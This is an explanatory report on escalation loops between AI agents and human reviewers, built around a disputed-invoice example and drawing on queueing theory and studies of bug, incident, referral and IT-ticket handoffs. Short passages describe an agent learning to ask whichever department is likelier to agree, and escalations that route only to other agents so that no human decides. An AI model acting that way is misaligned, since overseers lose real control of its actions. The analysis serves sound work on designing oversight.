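# Preventing escalation loops between AI agents and human reviewers

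## What an escalation loop is and what it costs

An escalation loop occurs when an AI agent and a person keep passing a case back and forth without getting closer to a decision. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a database search or a payment system. Organisations are giving agents more routine work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before. People usually remain involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 73% of the tool calls agents made through the company's public interface had a human in the loop in some way.

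An agent escalates when it passes a person a question it cannot answer or a decision it is not allowed to make. That person, the reviewer, answers the question or approves, changes or refuses the action the agent proposes.

For example, an agent that prepares a company's supplier payments might find an invoice for €8,600 against a purchase order for €8,000. It has no authority to pay an amount that differs from the order, so it asks a reviewer in the finance department what to do. The reviewer writes "please check the amount". The agent rereads both documents, finds the same €600 difference and asks again. The reviewer, who has many other requests open, sends much the same answer. The reviewer reasonably suspected a misread figure, and the agent did what the answer asked, but the supplier still hasn't been paid.

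A round is one request and its answer. It is productive if it adds information, narrows the question or settles part of it. The first round about the invoice was productive, though barely, because the second reading ruled out a misread figure. The next round ruled out nothing. One unhelpful answer doesn't make a loop, but the exchange becomes one if it continues this way.

Programmers also use "loop" for something they design on purpose. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes loops in which a coding agent works, checks its result and tries again until it reaches a stated goal. To decide whether such a loop is worth building, Macedo asks whether the result of one turn changes the next action. The same test works for escalation. A round is wasted if the reviewer's answer leaves the agent with nothing to do except send the same request again.

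### Shapes of loop, and what is not a loop

The invoice case is a back-and-forth between two parties. *Anvaya* (2015), a method for analysing the logs of issue trackers (databases where software teams record faults and requests), defines this pattern as a move from A to B and back to A, and also calls it "ping pong". How common it is depends heavily on the organisation. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) searched the histories of many software projects for issues that returned to an earlier holder. The median was about 0.5%, but one project, SecondLife, had about 25%. Some of these cycles are harmless, because two people working on an issue together will pass it back and forth, and the search method lets an organisation list such pairs as exceptions.

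A case can also travel in a circle through several teams or systems. Suppose the finance reviewer refers the invoice to purchasing, which placed the order. Purchasing replies that the warehouse must first confirm how many units arrived. The warehouse confirms the delivery and refers the price question back to finance. Each answer is sensible, and each team sees the case only once per lap, so nobody sees much repetition. Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2011) describe a real case from Windows Vista fault reports that mixed both patterns. Person A assigned a report to B with the message "You or [Person C]?", B passed it to C, C sent it back to B, and B found a fourth person, who fixed the fault after two weeks. *Object-Centric Analysis of XES Event Logs* (2025), which looks for ping-pong in the records of IT support teams, counts a return to the same team even if others handled the case in between.

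The third shape is the easiest to miss, because the same request comes back under a new case number. For example, the payment system might close every unanswered request at the end of the month. The next payment run then finds the same unpaid invoice and opens a new case, so the records show two short, closed exchanges. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) suggests that a fair number of reopened faults could point to instability in a software system. Unlike a reopened report, a case with a new number doesn't carry over the earlier history, so the count of rounds is lost.

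Some handoffs and questions are useful. Guo and colleagues found that passing a report on often helps to find the best person to fix it, and the typical Vista report changed hands twice. Anthropic examined why Claude Code, its programming agent, stops of its own accord, and found that 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. A person can settle most questions of this sort in one round. Claude Code also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is roughly what users would want. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that Claude itself did the classifying.

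There is also little sign that agents in general ask too often. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that the number of questions is a poor measure of an agent. In one of their worked cases, an agent may withdraw a question if it finds the answer in the records before the person gets to it, which makes it sensible to ask earlier. Asking earlier raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, but the total expected burden, counting delay, searching and the person's time, falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55 units. However, the model assumes that every answer settles the question, and loops arise when an answer doesn't.

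### What repeated rounds cost

Suppose each round settles a case with probability *c*, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A case needs exactly one round with probability *c*, exactly two with probability (1 − *c*)*c*, exactly three with probability (1 − *c*)²*c*, and so on. The expected number of rounds is the sum

*c* + 2(1 − *c*)*c* + 3(1 − *c*)²*c* + … = 1/*c*.

If the finance reviewer receives 40 new cases a day and spends 5 minutes on each round, the daily work is 40 × 5 / *c*, or 200/*c* minutes. A reviewer with seven hours for this work has 420 minutes.

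| Chance that a round settles the case (*c*) | Expected rounds per case | Minutes of review per day | Against 420 minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 250 | 170 to spare |
| 0.5 | 2 | 400 | 20 to spare |
| 0.45 | 2.22 | 444 | 24 short |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 500 | 80 short |

Halving *c* from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the work, although no more invoices have arrived. The smaller drop from 0.5 to 0.45 matters more, because the reviewer can't keep up once *c* falls below 200/420, or about 0.476. At *c* = 0.45 the reviewer can settle just under 38 of each day's 40 cases. After 20 working days the backlog is about 44 cases, more than a full day's review.

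This is a standard result in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) credits Takács (1963) with the model in which a finished job returns with a fixed probability, and cites later work by de Véricourt and Zhou on call-centre customers who ring again when the first call has not solved their problem. *Computing Customers Sojourn Times in Jackson Networks Distribution Functions and Moments* (2021) gives the total traffic in such a queue as the arrival rate divided by one minus the probability of return, which is the same as dividing by *c*.

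Waits can also be long when the workload stays under the line. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI output as a single queue. Its formula for average waiting time contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. For the finance reviewer, ρ is about 0.60 at *c* = 0.8, and the factor is about 1.5. At *c* = 0.5, ρ is about 0.95 and the factor is 20. The reviewer with 20 minutes to spare keeps up on average, but a supplier whose invoice is in dispute may wait a long time.

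Setting rules for when an agent must ask therefore requires knowing who will answer and how much time they have. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, connects the rules to the reviewers' availability and treats human oversight as a measurable property of the queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects to escalation policies that give only a percentage, with no estimate of how many cases people will receive. Even that estimate understates the workload if it counts cases instead of rounds, since forty cases a day can mean 50 rounds or 100, depending on *c*.

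Working faster to clear a backlog can make it worse. Suppose the reviewer cuts each round from 5 minutes to 4. If *c* stays at 0.45, the daily work falls from 444 minutes to 356, which solves the problem. But shorter answers tend to be vaguer, which lowers *c*. At 0.36 the gain is gone, and at 0.35 the work rises to 457 minutes, more than before the reviewer sped up. In general, working faster helps only if *c* falls by a smaller proportion than the time per round. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* describes the same problem in running AI models, where lowering quality to shorten a queue sends failed requests back into it.

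Bartolucci and Vivo show why a reviewer might behave like this without being careless. In their model, time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so when the queue is busier, an item needs a higher risk of error to be worth checking. In one calculation, when risky drafts become more common, the threshold for checking rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, and items below it go through unread. The reviewers in the model check drafts for mistakes rather than answer an agent's questions, so applying the result to those questions is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

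Limited field evidence suggests that haste can also lead reviewers to approve more work with less scrutiny. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents had improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

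A reviewer who approves without reading settles the case at once, which raises *c* in the arithmetic above and makes the queue look healthy. The finance reviewer could clear the whole backlog in an hour by approving every disputed invoice. A high *c* is a good sign only if the decisions are sound. If they aren't, some of the cases will come back as complaints or corrections, probably under new case numbers.

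A constant *c* is a simplification, because easy cases are settled early and hard ones remain. Suppose 30 of the 40 daily cases are easy, with a 0.9 chance of being settled in each round, and 10 are hard, with a 0.2 chance. The first round settles 29 of the 40, a rate of 0.725. The rate falls to 0.39 in the second round and 0.23 in the third. A manager who applied the first-round rate throughout would expect 276 minutes of work a day. The work would actually take 417 minutes, almost all of the reviewer's time, and the 10 hard cases would account for 60% of that work.

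Wang and colleagues derive a similar decline for an agent that searches records for a missing fact. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.21, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.14, because each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. Similarly, each failed round with a reviewer makes it more likely that this reviewer, given this request, cannot settle the case. But a round that produces new information can make the next round more likely to succeed. For the invoice, where the request and the answer both stay the same, *c* is close to zero after the first round, and 1/*c* has no useful upper limit.

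### People and agents as senders

Research on agents that hand cases to people is recent, most of it from 2025 and 2026. People have handed cases to other people for much longer and left better records, in software companies, in IT support and in hospitals, where departments return some of the referrals that family doctors send them. In much the same way as an agent, a sender who cannot settle a case passes it to someone with more knowledge or authority. The written request may leave out what the receiver needs, and the receiver has little time and may not be the right person. Causes in the request, the answer or the division of responsibility should therefore carry over to agents reasonably well, but the sender's motives may not. Guo and colleagues quote Microsoft staff who said that colleagues passed faults on just to get them off their own list, and it would be rash to assume that an agent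 has that motive.

Loops are also more likely with agents than with human senders because asking takes an agent almost no effort. An accountant who sends a colleague the same question three times has to write it, wait for the reply and put up with some embarrassment, which limits the number of rounds. An agent can produce a third request in seconds, and nearly all of the work falls on the person who reads it. People faced with too many requests may let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users had done this in 80 of the 290 reports it analyses, and for some of them the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

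Agents do not tire or grow impatient either. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how agents go wrong, reports that they often repeated an action that had already failed, such as clicking a link that did nothing. It tested agents at the third repetition, on the grounds that a person would normally have given up by then, and again at the sixth. Its examples were collected with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so agents may well repeat themselves less often now. But an agent that does not notice the repetition will not stop out of boredom, so its instructions or the software around it must make it stop.

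Finally, an agent may forget earlier rounds, whereas a human colleague who gets "please check the amount" for the second time remembers the first. Language models forget between runs, as Macedo points out, so a record of progress and decisions belongs in files outside the conversation. Without one, an agent that resumes the invoice case the next morning may treat the mismatch as a new discovery. Lost context can also leave the agent wrong about what the reviewer decided. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects a model to its tools and users, describes what can happen when that software restarts while an approval request is open. The process shutting down answers "cancel", and the agent takes this for a refusal, although the reviewer may never have seen the request.

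## Cases with no clear owner

The owner of a case is the person or team with both the authority and the duty to decide it. A reviewer with only the authority can pass the case on without breaking any rule, and a reviewer with only the duty can do little else.

The disputed invoice shows how a case starts to circulate. Suppose the supplier raised its price, a buyer in purchasing agreed by email, and nobody updated the order. The agent in finance finds the mismatch when it compares the invoice with the order, but the cause lies in purchasing. The case then goes round finance, purchasing and the warehouse. Each does some honest work, but checks only its own part and stops after showing that the fault lies elsewhere. Finance confirms that the agent read both figures correctly, a different buyer sees nothing wrong with the order, and the warehouse finds the right number of units.

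Stopping there also saves the team time. If showing that a case belongs elsewhere takes 20 minutes and finding its cause takes three hours, a team saves 2 hours and 40 minutes by passing the case on. A full lap through three teams takes an hour of work, so after three laps the teams have worked for as long as finding the cause would have taken, and the supplier is still waiting. No team notices, because each has worked on the case for only an hour. If one person had to keep the case until it was decided, that person could no longer get rid of it by saying "not ours" and would soon ask purchasing who last spoke to the supplier.

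### Why fault reports at Microsoft changed hands

Guo and colleagues give the fullest account of why this happens in *Not My Bug!* (2011). They wrote to 1,773 Microsoft employees from the 10% who had handled the most Windows Vista bugs, and asked why a report might pass through several people before someone fixed the bug. The 358 who replied had a median of 11.5 years in the software industry. The researchers sorted the replies into five causes, read 50 reports that had been reassigned more than five times, and analysed the whole Vista bug database, in which reports were reassigned 2.5 times on average.

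Reports most often changed hands because staff were looking for the root of the problem. When a program crashes after someone clicks a button, the report usually goes to the team that owns the button, although the fault may lie several layers below. Consistent with this, staff changed the component named in the report in 35% of the reports that changed hands, but in only 13% of those that didn't. Employees trying out early versions of the software often couldn't tell which component was at fault, and their reports changed hands 3.14 times on average, compared with 2.4 for reports from tests designed to isolate one component.

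Unclear ownership was a separate cause, because people can know what went wrong without knowing whose job it is to fix it. One respondent described faults that fell between the USB and portable device teams. Another complained that some teams kept a dispute going until somebody more important demanded a fix. The remaining causes were poor reports, disagreement about the right fix, and attempts to even out workloads. Several teams may be able to work around the same fault, and each may leave it to the others. Moving a report to a colleague with more time can speed up the fix, but some staff "parked" reports with colleagues only to make the workload look balanced.

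Guo and colleagues measured some of these influences with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The outcome was being reassigned more than five times, which happened to about a tenth of reports. Raising *e* to the power of a factor's coefficient gives the number by which that factor multiplies the odds.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of more than five reassignments multiplied by |
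|---|---|---|
| Someone raised the severity level | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Someone changed the type of fault | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Each change of component | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Each step up in initial severity | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Reporter and first receiver in the same building | −0.26 | 0.77 |
| Reporter and first receiver under the same manager | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Reports from people whose earlier reports had often led to a fix also moved slightly less. The model describes finished cases and can't predict new ones, since nobody knows on the first day how often the component will change. A fault that has been passed around for a month may also get a higher severity level for that reason, so reassignment may be a cause of high severity as well as a result. The effect of a shared manager is harder to explain this way, because the two people usually have the same manager before the report is filed. Guo and colleagues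 attribute the effect to easier conversation within a team. A shared manager can also tell one of the two people to keep the case, which may matter as much.

Returning a report to an earlier holder was often useful. The researchers compared the chance of a fix with a baseline, the fix rate for all reports with at least one such cycle, which Microsoft kept confidential. When person A passed a report to B and B passed it back, the chance of a fix was 1.11 times the baseline if this happened at the start of the report's history, 1.05 times in the middle and 0.96 times at the end. For cycles through seven people, the figures were 1.03, 0.99 and 0.88.

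Staff who answered a follow-up survey said that an early return usually adds information, such as the missing steps to reproduce a fault or a hint about who might own it. A late one often means that people disagree about whether to fix the fault, or that neither of two developers wants it. This plausibly explains the difference, but the late figures are also partly a product of the method. A cycle counts as late only if nothing came after it, so that group automatically includes cases that people gave up on. The study also counts a decision not to fix a fault as a failure, although such a decision settles the case. An agent's designer can conclude only that a return without new information is a bad sign, not that every late return is.

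On average, the 118 people in the follow-up survey judged 17.6% of reassignments harmful, and the median answer was 10%. Most called back-and-forth disputes uncommon, though some saw them often with shared components and near deadlines. The respondents had handled many reports or taken part in many cycles, so they may have judged their own habits leniently. Even if the true share is twice as high, a rule forbidding reassignment would block more useful transfers than harmful ones.

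### Does passing a case on cause the delay?

*An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) examines incidents, or unplanned interruptions and outages, in 20 Microsoft services. An on-call engineer assigns each incident to a team, which can pass it on if it thinks it isn't responsible. The share of incidents reassigned at least once ranged from 4.11% to 91.58% across the services and was above 40% in five of them. The study also reports that reassigned incidents took about ten times longer on average to reach the right team. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) repeats the tenfold figure but applies it to the time until engineers bring the problem under control.

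The tenfold figure is probably not a measurement of delay at all. In every one of the 20 services, the reported multiple equals one divided by the share of incidents reassigned, apart from rounding. In the service with 4.11% the multiple is 24.32, and 1/0.0411 is 24.33. In the service with 91.58% it is 1.09, which is 1/0.9158. This would happen if the calculation counted correctly assigned incidents as taking no time and compared the reassigned ones with the average for all incidents. If a share *r* of incidents changes teams and each of these takes *T* hours, the average over all incidents is *rT*, and

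*T* / (*rT*) = 1/*r*.

Because the hours cancel out, a service in which a wrong assignment delays an incident by five minutes would get the same multiple as one in which it delays an incident by five days. The multiple would also be lowest where reassignment is most common, as it is in the published figures. So the study is good evidence of how often incidents change teams, but not of how long this delays them.

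*Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that transfers are linked to delay. It covers a year of incidents across more than 3,000 teams at a large cloud provider, where median triage time and the amount of discussion both rose steeply with the number of transfers. But hard cases could produce this pattern even if transfers caused no delay. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 80 are easy and take one hour, while 20 are hard and take ten. Teams reassign 10% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, and the transfer itself takes no time. The 24 reassigned incidents would take 7 hours on average and the other 76 about 1.5 hours, even though the transfers caused none of the difference.

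There are good reasons to think reassigned incidents really are harder. Chen, He and colleagues tested six programs that choose a team from the text of the report. The best one chose correctly for 71% of all incidents but only 52% of those that people had reassigned. A program has no workload to protect, so the drop suggests that the reports were harder to place. Pham and colleagues found that most incidents with many transfers needed several teams to find the cause. For example, many virtual machines may lose their connection because of a broken network device, a power cut or a limit on usage. They also note that perfect routing wouldn't remove every transfer, because some internal teams have no direct contact with customers and must go through a team that does.

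In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that 14.3% of human-reported incidents changed teams, while automatic monitors sent 90.7% of theirs to the right team first time. A monitor can name the failing service in the title, but a person usually reports a symptom, which can have several causes. Incidents in generative AI services took 1.12 time units to bring under control, compared with 0.65 in other services (Microsoft doesn't publish the actual hours). Reassignment can explain only part of that gap, since more than 85% of human-reported incidents stayed with their first team. They also mention immature monitoring and slower kinds of repair.

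Difficulty therefore probably explains a good share of both the transfers and the delay. The rest is hard to estimate without an experiment, and the closest thing to one is the introduction of an automatic routing system.

### What happens when agents do the routing

In Triangle, the system that gives its name to the paper by Yu, Fang and colleagues, each engineering team has an agent with a description of the team's duties and access to its monitoring data. A coordinating agent picks several candidate teams for an incident. Their agents look up evidence, share it and vote. A team with more than half of the votes gets the incident. If no team wins, the coordinator drops these candidates to prevent a loop and uses the evidence so far to choose new ones. If no team has won after five rounds, the last vote or a human engineer decides.

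The researchers tested Triangle on three months of past incidents, then repeated the test without the step in which agents look up evidence.

| Rounds allowed | Correct team, full system | Correct team, without looking up evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 63.8% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 65.8% |

In the third round, the full system found the right team for about a third of the incidents that still lacked one, compared with only 4% without the evidence step. Both versions chose their first candidates in the same way and used the same voting rule. The full system uses evidence both to inform the votes and to guide the choice of later candidates, so the gap reflects both uses. This is the clearest evidence here that passing a case to yet another team helps very little unless someone learns something new along the way.

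The rule against loops can exclude the right team, because any candidate that falls short of a majority is left out of the next round. The high accuracy after five rounds suggests that this doesn't happen often, though a small organisation with only three or four possible owners would run out of candidates quickly.

In live use, six teams cut the average time for an incident to reach the right team by 18% to 91%, comparing the three months before and after the change. Better routing therefore seems to remove some of the delay, so difficulty doesn't account for all of it. However, the comparison has no control group, and the reductions don't follow accuracy closely. One team cut its time by 18% with 92% accuracy, and another cut its time by 72% with 64% accuracy. Some of the benefit may come from having a system that responds at once.

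Triangle's errors also often came from the organisation's own vague descriptions of each team's duties. The team with 64% accuracy received incident reports from monitoring templates that contained too little context, which shows that an automatic report helps only if it points to the source of the problem. Triage was more accurate for teams whose records explained why they had rejected earlier incidents. *Intelligent Triage* (2026), a later workflow in use at Microsoft Azure, attaches a justification to its routing decisions for the next team to see.

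A simpler version has run at Azure since mid-2024. Microsoft Azure's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a setup in which each team has an agent that accepts or rejects incoming incidents, and an engineer reviews the accepted ones. A rejected incident may go back to the previous team, move to a team named in the troubleshooting guide, or stay in the queue for an engineer. Sending it back could start a loop if the previous team's agent also rejects it, and two agents can exchange it far faster than two engineers could. Keeping it in the queue is slower but leaves it with a person. A sensible rule would be to allow one automatic return and then send the incident to an engineer.

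### When each side thinks the other should act

Doctors may know what a patient needs and still disagree about who should do it. Hysong, Esquivel and colleagues (2011), in *Towards successful coordination of electronic health record based-referrals*, held six focus groups with 30 primary care doctors and specialists at two medical centres for US veterans. The specialists complained that primary care doctors sent unnecessary referrals to avoid examining patients properly, while the primary care doctors complained that specialists cancelled referrals to avoid doing their own work. One primary care doctor was furious that a specialist service wanted a new order for a test because the patient had missed the appointment.

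The study recorded opinions and didn't check individual referrals, so it can't show which side was right. Both were probably right about different patients. Doctors on both sides agreed that the hospitals lacked a clear policy. Specialists had to review a referral within seven days and schedule the visit within 30, but no rule specified who should act after a missed appointment or who should give patients their test results.

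One doctor described sending a colonoscopy request to the gastroenterology service in their first year, not knowing that colonoscopies had a separate queue. The service cancelled the request, but the doctor's cancellation notices were switched off. The doctor thought that gastroenterology should have forwarded the request. Hysong and colleagues cite earlier research in which 7% of the referrals that specialists sent back for more work received no follow-up. Danish patients have similarly been caught between hospital departments.

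Participants reported few problems with the referral software, which let both sides read the whole patient record. Better access to information therefore won't settle a dispute about whose work something is, and neither will a deadline for replying. If the finance department promises to answer every agent within a day, a reviewer can keep that promise by returning the invoice without a decision. The deadline needs to apply to the decision, and someone has to be responsible for making it.

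### Escalations that reach nobody who can decide

The same problem can be harder to see when an agent escalates, because the escalation may not reach a person. tianpan.co's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent*, an engineering blog post, describes an agent that opened a support ticket whenever it was unsure. The support team had meanwhile installed its own agent to sort tickets. That agent passed difficult ones to a specialist agent, which escalated to a human by opening a ticket. An audit six months later found that no person had handled any of the escalations it sampled. The post doesn't identify the company, so the story is only an illustration, but it is plausible because the support team wanted faster answers and didn't know that anyone relied on a person reading the queue.

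The first agent couldn't detect the loop because the ticket system confirmed every request. The post recommends measuring the share of escalations with a recorded human action. That would catch this loop, although forwarding a ticket would also count as an action. A simple check before launch is to send a test case and follow it until someone with the authority to decide it has done so. The organisation would need to repeat the test whenever someone changes the queue.

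A second problem is a reviewer who lacks the authority to decide. Suppose the finance reviewer may approve payments up to €5,000. The reviewer looks at the €8,600 invoice, agrees that the new price is fair and writes "looks fine to me". The agent tries to pay, but the payment system blocks the payment because it requires approval from someone more senior. The agent reports this to the same reviewer, who gives the same answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates an advisory review, which leaves the action possible even after a rejection, from an effective gate, where the reviewer's decision changes what the system can do next. An approval can also be merely advisory, as it is here. The book's advice to "assign responsibility only where control exists" would rule out this reviewer for this invoice, even if they understood it well.

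A case may also lack a clear owner because two departments have authority over it. For example, finance might be allowed to settle any difference under €1,000, and purchasing any change of price. A €600 price difference falls under both rules. Each department may wait for the other, or finance may approve the payment and purchasing may forbid it. An agent that follows the most recent answer would switch between opposite instructions. It might also learn to ask whichever department is more likely to agree, which ends the loop but defeats the purpose of having a reviewer. The company needs a rule for which department's decision takes precedence, and the agent needs to know that rule before it asks.

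### Naming an owner in advance

The obvious remedy is to name an owner for each kind of decision before the agent starts work. For the invoices, the company could decide that the accounts payable manager settles all price differences up to €1,000, and name a deputy for absences. It should check that the payment system accepts the manager's approval and that the manager has time for the expected number of cases. The manager may ask purchasing about the price and the warehouse about the delivery as often as necessary, but keeps the case while they answer so that nobody loses track of the decision.

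The studies of Vista and of the veterans' hospitals did not test this remedy, but they support it indirectly, since people in both places blamed unclear responsibility for much of the passing back and forth. But it is likely to fail in some cases, particularly those that cross departments. To look up the owner of a disputed invoice, the agent must first find out whether the problem is a price change, a wrong delivery or a mistake in the order, which is most of the work. The leading cause of reassignment in the Vista study was the search for the source of a fault, which a perfect list of owners would have shortened only a little.

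One way around this is to separate responsibility for the case from responsibility for solving it. Pham and colleagues describe a small version of this at Azure, where teams sometimes dealt with incidents that belonged to another team, so the company added a field to record which team was really responsible. Even if the first reviewer of an agent's escalation can't decide the case alone, they could keep it until somebody qualified formally accepts it, so that someone is responsible for it from the start. But that reviewer must be able to get answers from other departments, and a junior finance reviewer may find that the purchasing department ignores their emails.

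A shared manager is the natural fallback, and the Vista data supports this, since repeated reassignment was less likely under one manager. In a large company, though, finance and purchasing may have no shared manager below the chief executive, who should not be deciding what to do about €600. For small sums, it may be cheaper to let finance decide even when nobody has found the cause. The company would sometimes overpay by €600, but that could still cost less than having three departments spend several hours on each case, provided that someone checks the total from time to time and notices if one supplier keeps overcharging.

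Lists of owners also go out of date. An Azure engineer told Pham and colleagues that teams reorganised so often that finding the right one was a challenge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a technical safeguard for a related problem among automated workers. Each time a task changes hands, its "ownership epoch", a kind of version number, goes up. The system that carries out the action then rejects any instruction with an old number. In the book's example, a worker keeps going because it had not been notified that it had lost authority, and only this check stops it. A payment system could likewise reject approvals from a former manager and direct the agent to the current one. The check works only if someone records the change of manager, and organisations tend to forget to do this.

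The people on the list also have to accept it. Some specialist services in the veterans' hospitals had written agreements setting out what primary care doctors should do before a referral. A few doctors welcomed them, while others ignored them or found them pretentious. An agreement that one side writes for the other is likely to get the same response in a finance department, so purchasing should help write any list that gives it work.

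Guo and colleagues propose a looser arrangement, in which staff assign a fault to a component or a keyword and engineers pick faults from a shared pool. They accept that this may weaken accountability but expect more reports to reach the right person sooner. A pool could suit agents whose questions need many kinds of expertise, since whoever knows the answer can take the question. If nobody takes a question, Guo and colleagues would have the system assign it automatically after a certain time. That step is essential when an agent is waiting on a decision, because nobody has to answer the question until it is assigned.

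## Requests that leave out what the reviewer needs

Even when a case has an owner, the agent may not send enough information for the owner to decide it. The agent with the disputed invoice reported only that the amount didn't match the order. The finance reviewer also needs to know whether the price or the quantity differs, how many units arrived, whether anyone agreed to a new price and when the payment is due. Having to ask for these details adds at least one more round.

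The number of extra rounds a case takes depends partly on how the reviewer asks for missing facts. Suppose a decision needs five facts, and a request includes each fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of requests are complete. If the reviewer asks for all the missing facts together and the agent supplies them, a case takes 1.41 rounds on average. If the reviewer asks for one fact at a time, it takes 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 rounds. The difference grows as requests omit more facts. With a probability of 0.7 per fact, only 17% of requests are complete, and the averages are 1.83 and 2.5 rounds.

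### IT support tickets and the paused clock

The best figures on such requests come from IT support. *Reducing User Input Requests to Improve IT Support Ticket Resolution Process*, by Gupta, Asadullah and colleagues, covers a large global IT company where employees file tickets and analysts resolve them within an agreed time. An analyst who needs something from the user sets the ticket to "Awaiting User Inputs", which pauses the clock. Of 154,092 software tickets closed in one quarter of 2014, 57% had at least one request for user input.

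After a user replied to a request, the next step was another request in 46% of cases. By the study's figures, about 38% of all requests came right after one analyst transferred the ticket to another. Of 95 users who answered a survey, 23% had left a ticket unresolved because analysts kept asking for input. Others restarted the case by filing a new ticket, hoping for a less demanding analyst.

Gupta and colleagues describe a ticket in which a user asked for a program to be installed, with an agreed limit of nine hours. The analyst asked for approval from the risk and operations team, which the user eventually attached. The analyst then paused the clock again with the comment "Will check and update soon", and later resolved the ticket without further input.

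| What happened | Time | Did the clock count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three periods with the clock running (10 min, 3 h 32 min and 2 h 10 min) | 5 h 52 min | Yes |
| Wait for the approval | 21 h 34 min | No |
| Wait after "Will check and update soon" | 66 h | No |
| Total for the user | 93 h 26 min | |

The support team met its target with three hours to spare, but the user waited almost four days. Attaching the approval at the start would have saved less than a quarter of that time. Most of the wait, 66 hours, followed a request that did not specify any action. Some of those hours may have fallen on a weekend, since the user's total includes time when the office was closed.

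Gupta and colleagues report that, overall, the resolution time users experienced was almost twice the measured time. Users waited a median of 21 hours for tickets with a 9-hour limit and 78 hours for those with a 36-hour limit. Requests for input explain some of the difference, but nights and weekends must explain some of it too.

The researchers applied keyword rules to 77,333 requests on installation tickets to find out how often analysts paused the clock without asking for anything. About 15% contained no request for information. Just over half of these were updates that work was in progress or would start soon. In others, the analyst said the job was done and asked the user to check it, and 645 contained no letters or digits. Two managers each checked about 100 of the classified comments and found no mistakes, but their check can't show how many the rules missed.

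The 15% could be too high, because it includes messages asking users to check an installation, which is a reasonable request even if it also stops the clock. Without those messages, the share falls to just under 10%. The 15% could also be too low, because it leaves out another 27% of requests, in which analysts told the user to call or message them. The managers didn't count these because the analyst may have asked a real question by phone.

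A time limit for reviewers creates the same temptation if the clock stops whenever they send a case back with a question. This is another reason to apply the limit to the decision itself, without pauses. Users in the study noticed empty requests and complained, but an agent may treat an empty question as real and answer it, which produces another round.

Analysts and users disagreed about why the real requests were necessary. Of 28 analysts, 18 ranked incomplete tickets as the most frequent reason, but only 11 of the 95 users did. Users more often blamed missing approvals or the complexity of the problem. The analysts also said they sometimes had to ask questions one at a time, because one answer determined the next question. The same can happen with the invoice if the warehouse received fewer units than the supplier charged for, because the reviewer will want to clear that up before discussing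 the price.

### Predicting what the analyst will ask

For the real requests, Gupta and colleagues propose asking the user the analyst's question when the user files the ticket. They trained a system on past installation tickets that first predicts whether the analyst will ask for anything. If it predicts a request, a separate yes-or-no classifier for each kind of information predicts whether the analyst will ask for it. The inputs include the description, the requested software's name and version, the platform, the time of filing and whether the ticket has an attachment. A user who asks for the latest version of Microsoft Office and leaves the version field blank should get no prompt, because the analyst can already do the job.

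The researchers tested the program on past tickets kept out of the training data, repeating the test with five random splits. They tested the first step and three of the classifiers, which covered software version, manager approval and IP address (a computer's address on the network). The best method was right in 95% to 99.8% of cases, compared with 54% to 73% for two simpler methods. They never ran the program at a working help desk, so they could not tell whether users would have supplied the information or how many rounds it would have saved.

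The published accuracy probably also overstates how well the program would work in practice. Analysts asked for the software version in only 1.2% of tickets, but the reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about half of the test tickets involved such a request. If so, the version classifier would wrongly prompt about 4.3% of the users who don't need to give the version. Among 10,000 real tickets, 121 would need the version, and the program would catch 114 of them. Even if the first step correctly filtered out every ticket with no request, about 240 other users would get a needless prompt. The classifier for approvals does much better, with about 377 useful prompts and 23 needless ones. Prediction therefore seems worthwhile for facts that analysts need fairly often and can recognise from the ticket. For facts they rarely need, a follow-up question may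 be less trouble.

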